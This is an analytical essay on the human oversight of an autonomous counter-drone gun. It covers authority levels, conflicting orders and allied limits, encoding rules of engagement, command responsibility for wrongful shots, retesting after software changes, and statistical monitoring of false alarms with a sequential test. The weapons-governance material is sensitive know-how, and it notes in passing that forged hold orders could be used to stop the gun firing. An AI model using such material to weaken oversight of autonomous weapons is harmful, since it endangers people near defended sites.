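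The passages Bloomberg quotes are too vague for a staff to set the gun's authority from them. "Initiates actions" could mean pointing a camera or firing a missile. "Human monitoring" could mean a supervisor who has 20 seconds to veto or one who can only watch. The chapter matters more as a sign of what the Joint Staff expects to need. Doctrine written on the assumption that machines will act first may also make it harder for a commander to justify waiting for approval.

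### Two commanders and an ally

Unity of command should prevent conflicting orders, but several people may have legitimate authority over the same airspace. Suppose the base commander has ordered the raid setting and a regional air controller then orders the gun to hold fire for ten minutes because a medical helicopter is crossing. A human crew would telephone someone to resolve the conflict, but for the gun, the rule for which order to follow must be written in advance.

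The safest rule is to let the gun do only what both the base commander's and the controller's orders allow. Here it holds fire for ten minutes. The rule can leave the gun with no permitted action, for example if one order allows fire only to the north and the other only to the south. The engagement manager should then alert both officers immediately, because each probably believes that the gun is working. An enemy could also try to stop the gun from firing by forging an order to hold, so even restrictive orders need authentication.

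Allied forces add another difficulty because each country sets its own limits. If an allied officer supervises the gun for a night and her government requires a person to approve every attack, the gun would have to stay at level 3 during her shift. In a raid, that would leave about 28 more drones unattacked. The base commander could avoid this by assigning one of the base's own supervisors to nights when intelligence indicates that a raid is likely, and giving her other shifts. The staff should settle this when they write the duty roster, since nobody will have time to compare national rules during an attack.

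Shared data can bypass national limits without anyone noticing. Suppose an allied radar labels objects hostile at a score of 0.80 and sends only the label. If the base's gun accepts the label, it is in effect working at a threshold of 0.80, whatever threshold its own order sets. Allies should exchange the score, the criteria and the sensor data, and a label sent without them should prompt the gun to examine the object but should not authorize it to fire.

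### Rules too vague for software

Rules of engagement often let forces fire at somebody who shows hostile intent. An experienced gunner judges intent from many small signs, but software needs measurable criteria. The staff might define hostile intent as "flies below 100 metres, heads for the base and ignores a radio warning". A surveyor's drone on a mapping run could easily meet the first two conditions, and it would probably meet the third because small civilian drones generally cannot answer a radio call. The definition is precise, but it could permit fire that the original rule would not.

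The order to the driverless vehicle has the same problem on a smaller scale. It requires the vehicle to report if its exposure to detection rises above "nominal limits", but gives no figure. It also requires a recommendation before a long detour, but does not specify whether the vehicle must wait for an answer. A programmer has to settle both points, and so makes decisions that the commander probably thinks are still open.

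Military lawyers in US Army units already review rules of engagement for consistency with the law, as Madison and colleagues note. They should also review the software version, with the staff officer who wrote it. One test is to give 50 recorded cases to the software and to several officers who have read only the original rule. If the officers agree with one another but not with the software, the rule has been translated into software incorrectly. If the officers disagree with one another, the rule is too vague to automate, and a person should keep making the decision until the commander has clarified the rule.

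### When the machine obeys and is still wrong

The gun could stay within every limit in its order and still destroy the rescue team's drone and wound a searcher. Commanders are criminally liable under the law of command responsibility for their subordinates' war crimes if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Miller wants to apply this standard to autonomous weapons.

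The law is an imperfect fit because it requires that a subordinate has committed a crime, and a gun cannot commit one. A prosecutor would have an easier case against the commander for their own conduct, such as ordering the raid setting without taking feasible precautions. Miller's standard still usefully describes what a commander should do before and after an attack, whatever the charge.

In Miller's view, a commander who used a well-tested weapon with reasonable limits would not be liable for an error that nobody could have foreseen. He compares such an error to a satellite-guided bomb that malfunctions and hits a civilian building. The error can be unforeseeable only the first time. Afterwards, the commander must investigate or report it and take reasonable steps to prevent another. A commander who carries on without doing so could face prosecution. CNAS likewise calls for an investigation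 of every unintended attack on people who are not fighting.

The distinction between first and later errors works for a hidden fault, but less well for errors that testers have already measured. Even with the supervisor's veto, the base expects to fire at something harmless on about one raid night in three. The first such shot is therefore expected, and a third may not be evidence of negligence. If the expected rate is right, three or more wrongful shots in three raids would happen by chance about 8% of the time, but five or more would happen less than once in 250 times. A commander who saw five and did nothing could hardly claim that the gun was working as expected. The kind of error also matters. A single shot at a helicopter would call for an immediate investigation, because the order requires a person to approve any shot at something that might carry a crew.

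Blame can also move up the chain of command. If a higher headquarters gave the base commander a false account of the gun's reliability, Miller would expect the higher commander to be disciplined for failing to train subordinates properly. The base commander would share the blame if the truth was reasonably available, for instance in a test report that nobody at the base had opened.

Investigators need evidence of why the machine acted. Miller thinks that if nobody can find out why a weapon did something unforeseen, its commanders may have to severely restrict or stop its use. The gun's record would show that the computer scored the rescue drone at 0.97, that the supervisor did not veto, and that no sensor was checking the heath. Investigators would then look first at the staff officer who wrote "an empty heath" into the order without saying who had to check it, and at the commanders who approved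 the order.

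## Suspending, changing and renewing authority in service

Suppose the gun did shoot down the rescue team's drone. The next morning, the regional commander has to decide whether the gun may fire without approval that night. The test report can't settle this, because the testers examined one version of the software, with one radar and one camera, over one heath, against the drones the enemy was flying at the time. Their error rates apply only while those conditions stay much the same.

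### What ends the validity of a test

Some software updates are harmless. An engineer can show, for example, that a new clock on the supervisor's screen has no connection to the classifier. But retraining can alter almost every number inside a neural network, and the new version may fail on objects that the old one recognised. The Department of Defense notes in its operational test manual that several training runs on the same data can produce different models. So even if a supplier retrains the classifier on the same pictures, testers have to measure its error rates again.

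The staff decide in advance how far each kind of change lowers the gun's authority, so that nobody has to argue about it during a raid. At level 3, the gun waits for the supervisor's approval.

| Change | Why the old results may not apply | Authority to fire until testers have checked |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained classifier | It may make new mistakes | Level 3, even in a raid |
| New camera or radar | The classifier receives signals unlike those in its tests | Level 3, and the supervisor identifies every target |
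| Move to another theatre | The birds, hobbyists, weather and ground are different | None until a commander there issues a new order |
| New enemy drone or decoy | The enemy may have found out what the classifier gets wrong | Level 3 if false alarms may have risen, unchanged if only misses have |
| Unexplained engagement | An unknown fault may recur at any time | None until somebody finds the cause |

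Reducing the gun's authority prevents wrongful shots but does not help the computer detect targets it misses, so missed targets need a different response. If the computer labels a new enemy drone "bird", the supervisor has to start watching the objects it classifies as harmless.

The shot at the rescue drone has an explanation, so the regional commander can restore the raid setting once a ground radar checks the heath for people. It would be much more worrying if the record showed that the gun had fired despite a score of 0.20, because it would have fired outside its limit and the commander could no longer trust its other limits.

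### Finding out what each object was

To monitor the gun, the staff need a record of every object it tracks, including those it dismisses as birds. With only a list of shots, they could not identify missed drones or calculate a false alarm rate, which requires knowing how many harmless objects flew past. Each entry should include the score, the software version, the visibility and a space for someone to add later what the object was.

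An officer fills that space using wreckage, camera footage, police and air traffic records, and complaints from people who have lost drones. Two reviewers then judge each doubtful object as hostile, harmless or unknown without seeing the computer's label. If they copied "hostile drone destroyed" from the computer's record, its measured false alarm rate would always be zero.

The reviewers should work for the testers and report to the regional commander, since the supplier and the crew both have reasons to conclude that the gun's decision was correct. They meet weekly, and within a day of any shot that somebody says hit a harmless object. They may lower the gun's authority at once, but only the regional commander may restore it.

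The buyer has to secure much of this in the contract. *Measuring AIES Trustworthiness* (Pomales, 2025), a set of recommendations on AI-enabled systems, advises buyers to specify how they will monitor a model to decide when it needs retraining, how they will replace it, and how users can correct it and report problems. Being able to swap models also lets the base return to the last tested version if a new one fails, provided that the enemy and the surroundings have not changed since.

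Bases that use the same software could find faults sooner by sharing their records, though each would still need its own figures. The Pentagon delivered more than 24,000 counter-drone systems to US Central Command in 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM*. If 100 of them ran the same classifier and each tracked 33 harmless objects a day, together they would track 3,300 a day, more than the imaginary base would in three quiet months.

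### Four false alarms among 100 objects

The staff can monitor the raid setting even in the quiet month, when there are no raids, because the computer still scores every object. They can count the harmless objects that would have passed the raid threshold, although the gun never fires at them.

In the original tests, the false alarm rate at the raid setting was 1%. The staff decide to withdraw that setting if the computer makes four or more false alarms among the next 100 harmless objects. If the true rate is still 1% and the errors are independent, the chance of this is:

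P(4 or more) = 1 − [P(0) + P(1) + P(2) + P(3)]

= 1 − [0.366 + 0.370 + 0.185 + 0.061] = 0.018

A sound machine would therefore lose the setting by bad luck 1.8% of the time. The rule is less good at detecting a machine that has become worse. If the true error rate had risen to 5%, the rule would detect the change 74% of the time, but at 2% it would do so only 14% of the time. The errors may also not be independent, since one hobbyist's drone could cause all four in an afternoon. The reviewers should investigate that only after the withdrawal.

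Withdrawing the setting does the base no harm until a raid comes. If one comes before the reviewers have finished, the commander has a harder choice. The staff's earlier weighting counts firing at a harmless object as equal to missing 20 drones. With that weighting, the total harm in a ten-minute raid is 32 if approval is required and 10 with a veto, if the false alarm rate is still 1%. At 5%, the totals are nearly equal, at 36 with approval and 37 with a veto. At 10%, approval is far better, at 40 against 73.

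The two arrangements perform equally well at a false-alarm rate of about 4.75%, and four false alarms in 100 suggest a rate of about 4%. That justifies a quick investigation, but it is a weak reason to make the gun wait for approval throughout a raid. The regional commander should therefore be able to restore the raid setting for one night, with written reasons, while the review continues.

### Checking after every object

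The figure of 1.8% applies only if the staff check once, after 100 objects. If they check the latest 100 each time a new object arrives, as would be natural, they are much more likely to suspend the machine because of chance alone. With 990 harmless objects in a month and a true rate of 1%, at least one run of 100 would contain four or more false alarms in about 36% of months. The staff would keep suspending a sound machine and would probably start ignoring the rule.

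Continuous checking needs a sequential test, a method that the statistician Abraham Wald developed for American military inspection during the Second World War. A simple version compares the old false alarm rate of 1% with a feared rate of 5%. The staff start with the number 1 and change it after each harmless object:

- for a false alarm, they multiply it by 0.05/0.01 = 5;
- for a correct result, they multiply it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96.

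The staff withdraw the raid setting if the number reaches 50. While the true rate is 1%, each new object leaves the number unchanged on average, because 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (0.95/0.99) = 1. The number is never negative and averages 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 50 and causes a needless withdrawal is at most 1/50, or 2%, however often the staff check it.

This test can respond sooner than the fixed rule, since three false alarms among the first 25 harmless objects are enough to trigger it. But at the hundredth object it requires five false alarms, while the fixed rule requires four. If the false alarm rate were 5% from the start, the test would take a little over 100 harmless objects on average to detect it, which is three to four days in the quiet month.

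A long run of good results makes the test slow to respond to new errors. After 100 objects without an error, the number falls to 0.016, and it would take five false alarms in a row to bring it up to 50. The staff therefore restart it from 1 each month and after every update. They accept up to a 2% chance of a needless withdrawal each month, or about 20% over a year.

### Objects that leave no evidence

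When the gun fires on a harmless object by mistake, it may destroy the evidence of the error. A burst of 20 rounds may reduce a surveyor's drone to a few pieces of burnt plastic, which would look identical to the remains of an enemy drone of the same model. Harmless objects that the gun does not fire on are easier to identify because they return intact.

Suppose the staff can identify 90% of the harmless objects that the gun does not shoot at, but only 40% of those it does. With a true false alarm rate of 5% and no vetoes, the gun shoots at an average of 2.5 of the 50 harmless objects on the raid night. The staff identify one of these and about 43 of the others, so they calculate a false alarm rate of 2.3%, less than half the true rate. The chance that the four-in-100 rule detects the problem falls from 74% to about 20%.

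Counting every unidentified target as harmless would be no better, because nearly all of them are hostile and the gun would fail after every raid. The staff should report the unknowns separately and collect evidence that does not depend on wreckage. Each month, they can fly their own drones and balloons past the unloaded gun. The quiet month also helps, because an object that would have passed the raid threshold is still in the air and somebody can find out whose it is.

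### The counter-drone memorandum

Under the American memorandum on counter-drone systems, signed on 28 September 2026, the services may repeat a weapon's safety review for the same configuration and use only if a material change has created a new risk, according to the St. Kitts Nevis Observer. The memorandum's interim and time-limited approvals also let crews use a system while others complete the longer-term documentation, according to ExecutiveGov.

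Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reports that the department also wants to cut the time needed to grant tested systems a separate approval, called an authority to operate, from months to days or weeks. A joint task force will keep a shared store of technical data, hazard assessments, safety measures and threat intelligence. Adding confirmed false alarms to that store would help staff at one base learn from mistakes at another.

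The corrected copy, dated 5 November, requires officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The changes Vincent describes are administrative. The new text drops its references to a particular deputy general counsel and sends completed legal reviews through the task force's legal adviser. None of the reported changes affects the rule on safety reviews.

There is a strong case for fast reviews. If a repeat review kept the imaginary base's gun at level 3 for three months, with two ten-minute raids a month, about 28 extra drones would get through in each raid, or more than 160 in total. Slow approval can also keep bad software in service. If a new enemy drone raised the miss rate from 5% to 40%, the computer would miss 20 of the 50 drones on each raid night until somebody approved an update that fixed the problem.

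Haste can also harm people outside the base. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that lawmakers criticised the Pentagon and other agencies for failing to coordinate their use of counter-drone lasers after two incidents in February closed airspace in Texas. The complaint was not about misidentification, but it shows why approval for one site may not suit another with different air traffic. The memorandum does not permit compromising public safety.

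### When a change to learned software is material

Officials can apply the rule on safety reviews fairly easily to a new barrel or a larger magazine, but much less easily to a classifier. Suppose testers replay recordings of 3,000 harmless objects through the old version and the retrained one, and each makes 30 false alarms. The old version's false alarms are all gulls, but ten of the new version's are helicopters. The new version is far more dangerous, even though the overall rate has not changed. Another retraining might alter millions of numbers inside the network without changing any label that matters.

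The size of the change and the overall error rate are therefore poor guides to whether an update creates a new risk. To find out, testers have to compare the two versions object by object, which may mean doing some of the work that the rule was meant to save. An official could avoid the problem by treating every retrained classifier as a new configuration, since the bar on repeat reviews would then not apply. Another might take "configuration" to mean only the gun, radar and camera, and approve the update on the supplier's word.

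*DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) has a similar gap. A weapon that needed senior review needs it again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. The gun is exempt from that review, though the services must still test changes to it. Pentagon testers had anticipated the problem. In slides from 2023, Alexander listed test requirements for systems built to change over time as a research priority and warned that the services might field AI before anyone could test it adequately.

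The base can make changes quickly and still be careful if it has a fast way to compare versions. Its staff treat any change that could alter a label as material until a replay of the recorded objects, which takes only hours, shows otherwise. If the replay finds no serious new errors, the new version runs beside the old one for two weeks without controlling the gun, and the reviewers examine every object on which the two disagree. In an emergency, the regional commander can shorten the two weeks and accept the extra risk in writing.

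Replaying recordings from the old camera cannot test a new one. The testers should also add new recordings every month and withhold them from the supplier, as they do with their other test data.

### Approval with an expiry date

An approval can last until somebody revokes it, or it can expire unless somebody renews it. The choice determines whether the approval continues when a busy official does nothing. Similarly, the choice between giving a supervisor a veto and requiring her approval determines what happens when she does not act.

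American civil aviation uses both open-ended and time-limited approvals. A type certificate, which approves an aircraft's design, lasts until its holder surrenders it or the regulator suspends or revokes it. A privately flown aircraft, however, generally needs an inspection every 12 months to keep flying. The rules also divide design changes into minor ones, which have no appreciable effect on airworthiness, and major ones, which need closer scrutiny.

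The base could divide the approval of its gun in the same way. The steel stop on the turret changes little, so its approval can stand until somebody alters it or an inspection finds damage. The classifier's test results should expire after three months, because by then the season will have changed and the base will have tracked about 2,970 more harmless objects for the testers to examine. The firing order for the quiet month already lapses after 30 days, but renewing it would be little safeguard if the tests behind it were two years old.

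An expiry date is useful only if the official can refuse to renew. Under the memorandum, an official who refuses would probably have to record a "risk of inaction", but might not have to give a comparable explanation for renewing on weak evidence. The base should require written reasons for both decisions.

The comparison with aviation is weaker in war. When regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes, passengers could take other aircraft, but people at the base have no other gun. Unlike the weather, an enemy studies the gun and adapts to it, so years of good service may count for little after a change of tactics. Air accident investigators usually recover wreckage and flight recorders, but investigators at the base may have only a patch of burnt heather to examine.

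An approval could also expire in the middle of a raid, and an enemy who learned the expiry date could plan an attack around it. The staff keep the date secret and begin each renewal a month early. If the tests are still unfinished when the approval expires, the regional commander may extend it once, for seven days. If it has not been renewed by then, the gun goes back to level 3 instead of switching off, so the supervisor can still approve about 20 shots in a ten-minute raid.
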